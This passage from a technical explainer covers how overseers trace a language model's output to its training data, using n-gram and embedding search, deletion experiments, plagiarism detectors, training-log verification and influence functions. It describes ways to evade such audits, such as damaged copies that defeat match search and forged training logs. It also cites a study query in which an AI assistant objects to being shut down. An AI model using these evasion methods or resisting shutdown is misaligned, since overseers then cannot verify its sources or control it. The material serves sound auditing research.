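The remaining option is to search by meaning. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so the search returns the passages whose lists are closest to that of the output, even if they share no words with it. Storage is manageable. At 250 tokens per passage and 768 two-byte numbers per list, the embeddings for OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 28 terabytes, a little less than the suffix array. But the search finds a nearest passage for every output, whether or not the output was copied from it. An embedding also mostly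 records what a passage is about, so independently written papers on the same topic can be closer to a disguised copy than the paper it came from.

### Deleting the text and training again

If a search finds no match, can the overseer conclude that the model didn't derive the output from its training data? Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, put this to a direct test for verbatim text:

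1. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded which documents it continued word for word for the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents.
3. They went through the data again and deleted every 50-token window that shared an n-gram with one of those 50-token sequences.
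4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and gave it the same openings.

Setting n to 50 deletes only exact copies of a sequence, and the new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences word for word. When n was 5, it completed about 1%.

One sequence that survived exact deletion came from a genealogy site and contained questions about the origin and crest of the Irish McSweeney family. The site has pages with the same sentences about other families, such as the Ragsdales, and a model that has trained on enough of these pages can fill in a surname from the prompt. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues searched the original data for close variants of a few surviving sequences, chosen at random, and found some every time. After the strictest deletion, the surviving sequences were mostly patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers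 found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a deleted text.

So finding no exact copy of a passage in the training data is weak evidence that the passage is original. Finding no shared 5-gram would be much stronger evidence, but hardly any real text would pass that test, so an overseer who required it would almost never certify an output. In the experiment, the 151,598 sequences made up about 0.02% of the data, but deleting everything that shared a 5-gram with them removed 31%.

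The experiment was also limited to fairly small models. It counted only continuations that matched word for word, so it doesn't measure how often a model retells the plot of a deleted novel in new sentences.

### Training on text that no search would match

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues then tried the reverse. They took passages of about 250 tokens that had appeared too recently to be in the models' training data, including a newspaper excerpt about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each passage, none of which shared an n-gram of a chosen length with the original. They briefly trained existing models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these copies and checked whether the models could continue the original passage.

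They damaged the text in three ways:

- Cutting it into overlapping chunks and surrounding each chunk with random tokens mostly failed when the chunks were 25 tokens long. With chunks of 100 tokens, some models succeeded.
- Replacing tokens at varying positions with random ones worked extremely well. Even when this destroyed about half the tokens in each copy, the smallest model could reproduce the passage word for word.
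- Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case was also generally effective. A tokeniser splits "THIS Is A stRing" into different tokens than "This is a string", so a search for shared tokens finds nothing.

Different copies are missing different tokens, so every word of the passage still appears somewhere in the set, and the model learns to fill the gaps. This often took only a few gradient steps, and larger models generally did better.

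A search that ignored case would expose the third trick, and a person who knew the passage might well recognise the damaged copies from the second. But each of these checks catches only one kind of damage, and a developer who wants to hide a source can choose another. Similar damage can also occur by accident. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues compare their methods to excerpts of an article and to transcripts with misspelled words and missing punctuation.

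### Copied ideas

A model may copy a method or a plot without copying any wording that a search could find. In a study by Gupta and Pruthi, experts judged 24% of 50 machine-written research documents to be copied. One of these proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers, and each part of its method corresponded to a part of a 2023 paper. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper confirmed the match. Reviewers in the earlier study by Si and colleagues had assessed the same proposal for novelty without noticing it.

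The search that exposed such cases relied on people who knew the literature. Gupta and Pruthi generated five proposals on each of twelve topics that researchers said they knew well, and had an expert choose three from each set to investigate. Two experts also examined 14 documents that other research groups had published as examples of good machine-written research. The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which caused some false alarms. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the expert's score by two points or more, and the 24% figure includes these corrections.

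Gupta and Pruthi needed many proposals with known sources to test automatic detectors, so they had GPT-4o write a disguised copy of each of 480 papers. They tested two commercial language models, the plagiarism service Turnitin, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers partly by comparing embeddings.

| Detector | Copies caught |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the source in front of it | 88.8% |
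| GPT-4o, with the source in front of it | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a search engine for papers | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, with a search engine for papers | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7% |
| OpenScholar (36 copies) | 0% |
| Turnitin (36 copies) | 0% |

These results resemble Christiano's example of the two novels. A detector that has both texts usually detects the copying, and most failures come from not finding the source. GPT-4o's success from memory is probably a special case, since it had written the copies itself.

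The test was easier than real detection because each document was a deliberate copy of a single source, made with GPT-4o. It also contained only copies, so it can't measure the false positive rate, and a detector that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100%. OpenScholar was designed to answer questions from the literature, not to detect plagiarism, so its result should be read with some caution. But it did little better on the real cases. For each document that the experts and source authors had judged to be copied, it suggested four or five related papers, and these included the true source for only one document.

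Suppose that 24% of proposals are copies, and that GPT-4o with a search engine catches 68.5% of them, the best realistic figure, and never flags an original one. A proposal that passes would then have a 9% chance of being a copy, so passing would be useful evidence of originality. But the checks actually in use seem to be much weaker. In the system that wrote most of the proposals, a similar check discarded only about 1% of them.

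### Matches without copying

A match doesn't necessarily mean that the model copied, either. Liu, Min and colleagues searched the training portion of the Pile for phrases from human-written documents in its validation portion, after removing training documents that overlapped too much with them. At each token, they measured the longest run of text just before it that also occurred in the training portion. The median run was six tokens long and the average about eight. The people who wrote these documents weren't copying from the Pile, so matches of this length should be expected in a model's output even when it is original.

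Machine text can have longer matches with the training data because of how its tokens were selected, rather than because of any particular source. The matches are longer than those in human text when the program always picks the most probable token, but about as long when it picks randomly from the likelier tokens. The overseer should therefore find out how the tokens were selected and compare the output with human texts on the same subject.

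The product of token frequencies in OLMoTrace's second step suggests a rough test for coincidence. If words occurred independently, the expected number of appearances of a phrase in $N$ tokens would be about

$$N\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of its $i$th token. Five words that each make up 1% of the text would occur together about 460 times in 4.6 trillion tokens by luck alone. Five words that each make up one in 100,000 would practically never do so. But words aren't independent. The name of a government department consists of fairly rare words in a fixed order, and everyone who writes about the department uses it. A low product makes blind luck an unlikely explanation without showing that one text derives from the other.

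Liu, Blanton and colleagues demonstrate their program with examples of text that OLMo's output shares with its training data. In an answer to a competition problem, OLMo calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10, and the same line occurs in its post-training data. Any competent student would write that line. In a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMo wrote "I'm going on an adventure", a phrase that also occurs in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Copying of some kind is much more plausible here, but the fan fiction may be only one of many texts that use the phrase, and its author may have taken it from somewhere else.

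The number of documents that contain a run helps to separate these cases. If a phrase appears in thousands of documents, the match doesn't identify any one of them as the source. If a run of thirty unusual words appears in exactly one, coincidence is unlikely, though the output and the document may both quote a text outside the corpus. Influence functions address the separate question of whether the document influenced the model.

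### Whether the corpus is the right one

All of these searches assume that the overseer has the data that the developer used. Even if an honest developer shares all of it, the original source of an idea may not be there. OLMo 2's post-training data includes conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. An idea could pass from a book into ChatGPT, from there into WildChat, and then into OLMo. A search of OLMo's complete training data would find the conversation but not the book.

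A dishonest developer could simply leave the novel out of the corpus that the overseer gets to see. To prevent this, the overseer might demand a log of the training run with the weights $w_i$ before each step and the batch of texts $x_i$ used in it. The overseer then repeats some or all of the steps. If $g(w_i, x_i)$ stands for the weights that a gradient step on the batch produces, the log passes when

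$$\lVert w_{i+1} - g(w_i, x_i)\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is necessary because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so that an honest repetition also gives slightly different weights.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer can forge such a log. The paper concerns users who ask a developer to remove their data from a model, but the method would work as well for hiding a novel. The developer trains on the novel as usual. For each step that used the novel, the developer then looks for a batch $\tilde{x}_i$ that doesn't contain it but leads from $w_i$ to almost the same $w_{i+1}$, and logs that batch instead. The weights in the log are real, and every step passes the check.

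Finding a substitute is easier than it sounds, because a gradient step uses the average over all the examples in a batch, and averages of large random samples are similar. If the update from a single example has mean $\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2$, and $\bar{g}$ is the average over $b$ random examples, then

$$P\big(\lVert \bar{g} - \mu\rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

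Doubling the batch size halves the bound. When batches are large, nearly all of them give almost the same update, so the forger only needs to try some random ones and keep the best.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps were off by about $10^{-6}$. Even when the forger could draw on only 1,000 images in total, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$. They conclude that a training log can't formally prove that certain data was absent from training.

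*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* calls forged logs of this kind "proofs of repudiation". The forgery worked for at least 98.8% of the handwritten digits in one dataset and 87.8% of the small photographs in another. The exceptions were outliers, images so unlike the rest that no other images gave a similar update. This helps an overseer a little, because a distinctive novel is both the most likely to be worth copying and the hardest to replace in a log. But a large language model's batch may contain millions of tokens, in which case one page of the novel contributes so little to the average that even a poor substitute might pass.

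Neither study forged the log of a language model, and Thudi and colleagues note that forgery may not get past every checking scheme. If the overseer could repeat the training on identical hardware with no rounding differences, the tolerance could be zero, and a forged step with an error of $10^{-6}$ would fail.

A forger also needs to be free to choose the batches afterwards. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for the developer to commit in advance to the random seed for the training run. If that seed determines the order of the texts, the developer can't later assemble convenient batches. The paper also proposes a second check. A model temporarily fits the texts it has just trained on unusually well, so the overseer can test whether a text in the log was in the training data at that point.

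The same effect might help detect an omission from the training log if a forger has changed the list of texts but not the weights. If the developer trained on a novel that is missing from the log, the weights saved shortly afterwards should have a lower loss on it than those saved before or much later. An overseer who has a particular novel to check and all the saved weights could look for this dip. It will be small for a single document in a large batch, and if the developer saved the weights only every thousand steps, it may disappear before the next save.

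## How influence functions trace an output, and what they cost

A search of the training data can find documents that resemble an output, but it can't show that any of them affected it. Training-data attribution methods try to estimate each document's causal effect on the output.

The claim usually concerns the leave-one-out effect,

$$\text{LOO}(z) = f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta^*)$$

where $z$ is a training document and $\theta^*$ stands for the weights of the trained model. $\theta_{-z}$ stands for the weights that the developer would have got by training again without $z$, and $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the disputed output after its prompt. If the effect is −2.3, the output is about a tenth as likely without the document.

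Measuring the effect of every document in OLMo's training data would take 3.2 billion training runs. An influence function uses one trained model to estimate them all. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose that there are $N$ training documents and that training finds the weights with the lowest average loss. Now give the document $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

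$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i;\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z;\theta)$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, this is ordinary training. With $\epsilon = -1/N$, the extra term cancels the document's share of the average, which is the same as removing the document.

The next step is to see how the best weights move. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so for every $\epsilon$

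$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L(z_i;\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z;\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

If $\epsilon$ grows a little, the document adds some slope of its own, and the weights have to shift until the other documents cancel it. Differentiating at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z;\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\theta^*)$$

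$H$ is the *Hessian* of the average loss, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Each entry is how much the loss's slope for one weight changes when another weight changes. $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of $H$.

The last step is to see how the output's log-probability moves with the weights, which takes only the chain rule:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\theta^*)$$

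From right to left, $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights, $H^{-1}$ converts that push into a change in the weights, and $\nabla f$ measures how much that change affects the output's log-probability, $f$. Removing the document changes $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}(z)/N$.

The formula can also be applied to a document $z$ that wasn't in the training data, in which case it estimates the effect of adding $z$. A novel that the model never trained on can therefore get a high score, so an overseer has to establish membership separately.

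### A check on four numbers

The mean of a few numbers is a simple trained model with one weight, and it is easy to retrain. If the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and each has the loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, and the Hessian is 1, so $d\theta^*/d\epsilon = 6$. Removing the 10 means setting $\epsilon$ to −1/4, so the formula predicts that the mean will fall by 1.5, to 2.5, whereas the actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

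The prediction has the right direction but is a quarter too small. The exact answer for any $\epsilon$ is $(4 + 10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, and the influence function approximates this curve by its tangent at $\epsilon = 0$. For $N$ numbers, the influence function divides the removed number's distance from the mean by $N$ instead of $N-1$. With a billion documents, that difference wouldn't matter.

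Suppose the output is the number 5, and the model gives it the log-probability $-\tfrac12(5-\theta)^2$, up to a constant. The slope of $f$ at $\theta = 4$ is 1, so the predicted change is again −1.5, but the true change is −4. If the data instead contain a thousand copies of each number, the formula predicts that removing one 10 causes a change of −0.0015, which agrees with the exact answer to about one part in a thousand.

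That small number is correct for removing one copy, which leaves the other 999 copies of 10 in the data. The scores of all thousand copies again add up to −1.5, but removing them all would change $f$ by −4. Most such methods assume that the effect of removing a set of documents is roughly the sum of their separate effects, according to *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for attribution. An overseer who wants to remove a novel together with its reviews, summaries and quotations depends on this assumption.

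### Approximating the Hessian

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill two million terabytes. Inverting the Hessian would take on the order of $10^{27}$ operations, while training the model on 20 billion tokens takes about $10^{20}$ (roughly six operations per weight per token).

Even with unlimited computing power, the inverse of $H$ may not exist. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, so the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) therefore replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. $G$ is a related matrix that has no downward curvature, and the small constant $\lambda$, called damping, adds a little upward curvature in every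 direction. This makes the formula well defined but changes what the scores estimate.

The overseer needs only the product of the inverse with one vector, $v = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$, which is best computed once for the disputed output. Each training document then requires one gradient and one *dot product*, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. An older method, LiSSA, approximates $v$ by repeated correction, but it often needs thousands of steps that each take at least as much computation as a gradient. In a test on a very small language model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that another method, Arnoldi iteration, gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation per pair of texts as EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues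 chose.

The approximation that needs the least compute leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradients of the output and the document directly. This ignores how strongly other documents constrain each weight. In a hypothetical model with two weights, the first handles common grammar and has a curvature of 100 because many documents constrain it. The second handles a rare name and has a curvature of 1. The output's gradient is (3, 1), document A's is (3, 0) and document B's is (0, 2). The dot product gives A a score of 9 and B a score of 2. Dividing each weight's contribution by its curvature lowers A's score to 0.09 and leaves B's at 2. Document A shares only grammar with the output, and removing it would barely change a weight that so many other documents constrain.

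EK-FAC keeps much of this correction. For one token, the gradient of a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs is a product of two short lists: the $M$ numbers that entered the layer, and the $P$ slopes of the loss with respect to the numbers that left it. The method uses this in four steps:

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each layer has its own, much smaller table.
2. Treat a layer's inputs as independent of its output slopes. The layer's table then splits into an $M \times M$ table $A$ for the inputs and a $P \times P$ table $S$ for the slopes.
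3. Find the directions in which $A$ and $S$ vary independently (their eigenvectors), and combine them into directions for the whole layer.
4. Measure how much real gradients vary along each of those directions, and divide by that amount plus the damping.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table has 281 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about 34 million. Steps 1 to 3 are an older method, K-FAC, if one inverts $A$ and $S$ directly. Step 4 adds the correction that makes the method EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature.

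Grosse and colleagues need to fit these tables only once per model. They applied the method to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, but only to the weights in the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a model's weights. Because they studied pretrained models, their scores cover only how pretraining made a response possible, not the effects of later training on conversations.

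### Shrinking the gradients

A gradient has one entry for each of the model's weights. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, one document's gradient takes up 15 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and the gradients of a billion documents would take up 15 million terabytes.

Random projection shrinks the gradients by multiplying each one by the same table of random numbers, which reduces billions of entries to perhaps thousands. If two gradients have length one, projecting them to $k$ numbers changes their dot product by only about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.004 when $k$ is 65,536. An error of that size can hide a weak match but doesn't matter for a strong one.

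TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues published in 2025, combines projection with several other corrections:

1. Compute the document's gradient and divide each entry by its typical size during training, which the training program's optimiser has already recorded.
2. Project the result to a shorter list.
3. Use the average products of such short lists, from both training documents and queries, in place of the Hessian to scale down the common directions.
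4. Scale the list to length one.

The score is the dot product of the document's list with the output's list. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain that the last step stops documents with unusually large gradients from dominating the results. But it also discards the size of the effect, so a TrackStar score can rank documents but can't show how much more likely a document made the output. An overseer who wants to certify an output needs to know whether even the top-ranked document had much influence.

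The projection table can itself be too large. Reducing a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights to 4,096 numbers takes a table with 69 billion entries. LoGra avoids this by using the two lists that make up the gradient, the layer's inputs and its output slopes. It reduces each list to 64 numbers, then multiplies the shortened lists to get 64 × 64, or 4,096, numbers for the layer. This takes two small tables with about half a million entries between them, and the program never has to write out the full gradient.

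*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a library that combines this two-sided projection with EK-FAC. The library used 28.5 gigabytes of GPU memory to process one sequence at a time for a 7-billion-parameter model. Bergson, which ran EK-FAC without the projection, needed about 440 gigabytes across four GPUs.

### The cost of scoring a corpus

All of these shortcuts still require computing a gradient for every document. Doing this once for the whole training set takes about as much compute as one epoch of training, which is often close to all the compute used in pretraining. Grosse and colleagues put the cost at millions of dollars for the models of 2023, and a naive program would have to repeat the computation for each query. Fitting the approximation of the Hessian takes one more pass over the data for TrackStar or K-FAC and two more for EK-FAC, unless the overseer fits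 it on a sample.

An overseer can spread the computation over many outputs in two ways. Grosse and colleagues compressed the vectors $v$ for hundreds of queries, held them all in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. This requires the overseer to have the outputs in advance. The overseer can instead store the projected gradients on disk and compare later outputs with them. At 65,536 two-byte numbers per example, the gradients for a billion examples take up about 131 terabytes. OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens make about 9 billion sequences of 512 tokens, whose projected gradients would take up 1.2 petabytes, compared with about 32 terabytes for a suffix array of the same text.

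Bergson, by Quirke and colleagues, supports both scoring on the fly and building a store that later queries can reuse. Scoring on the fly needs little storage and no lossy compression, but each new query requires another pass through the training data. That may suit a court with one disputed paragraph, while an overseer who judges outputs all day would want the store.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran EK-FAC with two-sided projection on four H200 GPUs, using sequences of 512 tokens. The last column extrapolates from the speeds they measured to give a rough estimate of the GPU-hours needed for a billion sequences.

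| Parameters (billions) | Sequences per second | GPU-hours for a billion sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 337 | 3,300 |
| 7 | 83.9 | 13,000 |
| 32 | 16.1 | 69,000 |
| 110 | 5.6 | 198,000 |

Processing 9 billion sequences with the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 120,000 GPU-hours, or $240,000 at an assumed price of two dollars per GPU-hour. A large developer could pay this once to build a store that serves every later query, but could hardly pay it for each disputed story. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements, which covered only 512 sequences each. They included the fixed time needed to fit the Hessian approximation, so a long run might take less time per sequence, but they left out storing and moving the results.

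Researchers have so far scored much less text than this:

| Work | Largest model | Training text scored | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | 10,000 sequences per query | Keyword filter |
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million sequences (5.1 billion tokens) | Unfiltered sample |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | 5 million sentences | Mostly a random sample |
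| Quirke and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 130 million tokens | The whole fine-tuning set |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | 110 billion parameters | 512 sequences | Speed test |

Sindlinger and colleagues trained their largest model on only 5.6 billion tokens, but scoring the full corpus would still have taken too much compute. Quirke and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning data. They traced a model's answers to biosecurity questions back to all the text used to fine-tune it, even though their method, MAGIC, is much more demanding and works backwards through the training run step by step.

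In tests by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, MAGIC agreed far better with actual retraining than EK-FAC or TrackStar, but it is hard to scale. Tracing 64 queries to 512 short sequences in GPT-2 took 1,265 seconds with MAGIC, 34 with TrackStar and 17 with their own EK-FAC. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, MAGIC ran out of memory on a 183-gigabyte GPU. Step-by-step methods also have to match the way the model was trained. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that earlier methods of this kind assumed a simpler optimiser than AdamW, which most developers use.

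On a single machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson could handle models of up to 72 billion parameters with plain gradient similarity and 14 billion with EK-FAC. For anyone with the weights, the data and a few good GPUs, the main obstacle is therefore now the size of the corpus rather than the size of the model.

### Tracing a plot instead of a wording

In all of this, $f$ has been the log-probability of the output's exact words. That is an awkward choice when the overseer suspects a disguised copy. Bergson also accepts a rating as the thing to trace. The overseer has the model write several stories from the same prompt, and a judge, usually another language model, gives each story $y_i$ a rating $r_i$ for how strongly it shows the feature in question. If $\bar r$ is the average rating, the gradient to trace is proportional to

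$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y_i)$$

This gives a direction in which to change the weights so that highly rated stories become more likely and the others less likely. Jaburi and colleagues used the method to find training data behind a model's harmful behaviour. An overseer could in principle have the judge rate how closely each story follows the plot of the disputed one, then look for the documents that made such plots more likely. This would need several stories that vary enough, and a judge that can recognise the plot under different wording.

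### With less access

An outsider usually lacks the target model's weights. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead trained a proxy model on the same data and computed the scores on that. This worked reasonably well when the proxy was from the same architecture family as the target, even if the two differed in size. When they picked the proxy's architecture at random, its scores didn't match the target's, even after they had trained it to imitate the target's answers. They conclude that attribution is infeasible for someone who knows nothing about the target's architecture.

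Their experiments all assume that the outsider has the full training data, which commercial developers seldom release. The summary of the data that the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish isn't enough to compute a gradient for each document. The step-by-step methods also require checkpoints. Developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final weights, so outsiders can use those methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

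Zhang, Deng and colleagues also found that scores from untrained models were still informative. This helps people who want to select training data with little compute, but it is a warning for an overseer. An untrained model can't have learned from the novel, so these scores must partly measure a similarity between texts that exists before any training. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that the model learned something from the document.

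### Documents that nobody scored

To save computation, Grosse and colleagues first ranked the training sequences with a variant of BM25, the keyword score that OLMoTrace also uses, and computed influence only for the top 10,000. In a corpus of a billion sequences, this leaves 99.999% without an influence score. That does little harm when the goal is to find some interesting influences, but it is a serious problem for certifying that an output is original, because an overseer can't rule out unscored documents as sources.

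The filter also discards the documents that should most worry an overseer. One query in the study was a response in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence in the unfiltered sample was a scene from a novel in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, is about to lose its crew, and it shared little wording with the response. After filtering, the top result was a monologue about chronic illness. With the smallest model, the top sequences mostly shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response, so a keyword filter probably loses more as models grow. Grosse and colleagues warn that the filter hides cases where a model generalises between texts with few words in common, and a disguised copy is such a case.

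They also estimated that, for most queries, they would have to scan about 5 million unfiltered sequences to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. If that is right, a corpus of a billion sequences contains about 2,000 that are this influential, and the filter's top ten are only a small fraction of them. The estimate relies on a curve fitted to the highest scores in a sample. The queries were about general knowledge and behaviour, and the estimate might be quite different for a response copied from one rare document.

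A random sample avoids the filter's bias but is no better at ruling out a particular book as a source. A novel of 100,000 tokens makes about 195 sequences. If the overseer scores a random 10 million of OLMo's 9 billion sequences, the sample has only a 20% chance of containing any part of the novel. If none of the 10 million has a high score, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in every 10 million sequences in the corpus do. That still allows about 2,700 high-scoring sequences in the whole corpus, as many as nearly fourteen such novels would make.

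Even if the store holds gradients for every document, the overseer's search may not score them all. Bergson can compare a query with every entry, which guarantees that any document outside the top hundred scores lower than the hundredth. It can also use an approximate index, which is faster because it skips most entries, but a skipped document could score higher than the hundredth.

The problem is much smaller when an author comes forward with a novel. Once the approximation of the Hessian is ready, the overseer can score all 195 sequences of the novel in a few seconds, at the speed measured for the 7-billion-parameter model, without filtering them first. To score summaries, reviews and translations as well, the overseer first has to find them in the corpus, which again requires a search by keywords or by meaning.

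## How reliable influence scores are

A low influence score can rule out a novel as the source of an output only if the score is close to the true leave-one-out effect. The score can be far off because the formula estimates a different quantity, because the effect itself changes from one training run to the next, or because the program only approximates the formula. Even a perfect estimate of the effect can miss a source that appears more than once in the training data.

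### What the formula estimates

The obvious way to check an influence score is to remove the example, retrain, and compare. Basu and colleagues did this for neural networks in 2020, found that the scores often failed to predict the result, and called influence functions "fragile". Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the cause and split the discrepancy into five parts:

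1. The derivation follows the weights as they move from their present position, but retraining starts again from the initial weights. A neural network has many good settings of its weights, and retraining may arrive at a different one.
2. Damping, the small constant that makes the Hessian invertible, acts as a penalty for moving away from the present weights. Real retraining has no such penalty.
3. Because training usually stops short of a minimum, a model that continues training without the document also improves on everything else, and that improvement has nothing to do with the document.
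4. The formula replaces a curve with its tangent.
5. The program only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

In the neural networks they tested, the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the discrepancy. In a small language model, unfinished training contributed the most. The tangent and the approximate inverse mattered much less, which suggested that the program was computing something accurately, just not the leave-one-out effect. Bae and colleagues identified it as the solution to this problem:

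$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(h_\theta(x_i),\,h_{\theta^*}(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{N}L(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for training example $i$, and $D$ measures how far that prediction has moved from the trained model's. The solution makes the trained model forget the document $z$ a little, so it does slightly worse on $z$ while its other predictions and its weights stay nearly the same.

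To compare the two, they trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and removed one random example at a time, 20 times. The table shows how well the influence scores correlated with the actual changes in loss.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Further training from the trained weights | Forgetting problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network (MLP) | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
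| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, chance can produce correlations of about ±0.2, so several of the retraining figures are indistinguishable from zero. Comparing only the order of the examples changes even the −0.55 correlation to 0.01.

Bae and colleagues argue that the forgetting problem is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It suits a certificate of originality less well, because that depends on what a model would have written if it had never trained on the novel. Grosse and colleagues used the same target for large language models, so their scores aren't direct estimates of the leave-one-out effect either. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a mixture of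 data are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't justify a conclusion about another.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable result. It proves that influence functions can approximate how a real training run responds to a document's weight, even if the loss has many minima. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the influence function and the step-by-step calculation reached about 90% late in training. The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way and that training continues long enough to settle into a minimum. A language model that stops after about one pass through its data is unlikely to meet these conditions.

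### Noise from the random seed

The random seed also affects the trained model, so part of any change after removing a document comes from the seed. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) studied how sensitive the leave-one-out effect and several attribution scores are to this noise. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports Nguyen and colleagues' observation that the noise often overshadows the effect of removing a single example.

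How much this matters depends on the size of the document's effect. Suppose an output's log-probability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5, and removing a document lowers it by 0.01 on average. To measure that drop with a standard error of 0.005, an overseer would have to train 20,000 models with the document and 20,000 without it. If removing the document lowers the log-probability by 2.3, which makes the output a tenth as likely, one model of each kind would usually be enough to notice. Random training examples, like those Bae and colleagues removed, mostly have tiny effects. The source of a copied passage should have a large one, unless other documents can take its place.

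Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose to attribute the whole distribution of models that training could produce. If $\mu_D$ is the distribution of some measurement, such as an output's log-probability, over training runs on the dataset $D$, then the influence of a document is

$$\text{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(\mu_D,\ \mu_{D\setminus z}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ can be the difference between the two averages, the difference between the variances, or a distance between the distributions as a whole. In a simple curve-fitting task, the training point that shifted the average prediction most was different from the one that changed the distribution most. Removing the latter shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

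A measure based on averages could mislead an overseer in a similar way. Every training run that includes a certain novel might give a paragraph a small probability. Without the novel, nearly every run might give the paragraph no chance, while a rare run might make it very likely. The average probability could be the same in both cases, even though nearly every copy of the model that can write the paragraph can do so because of the novel.

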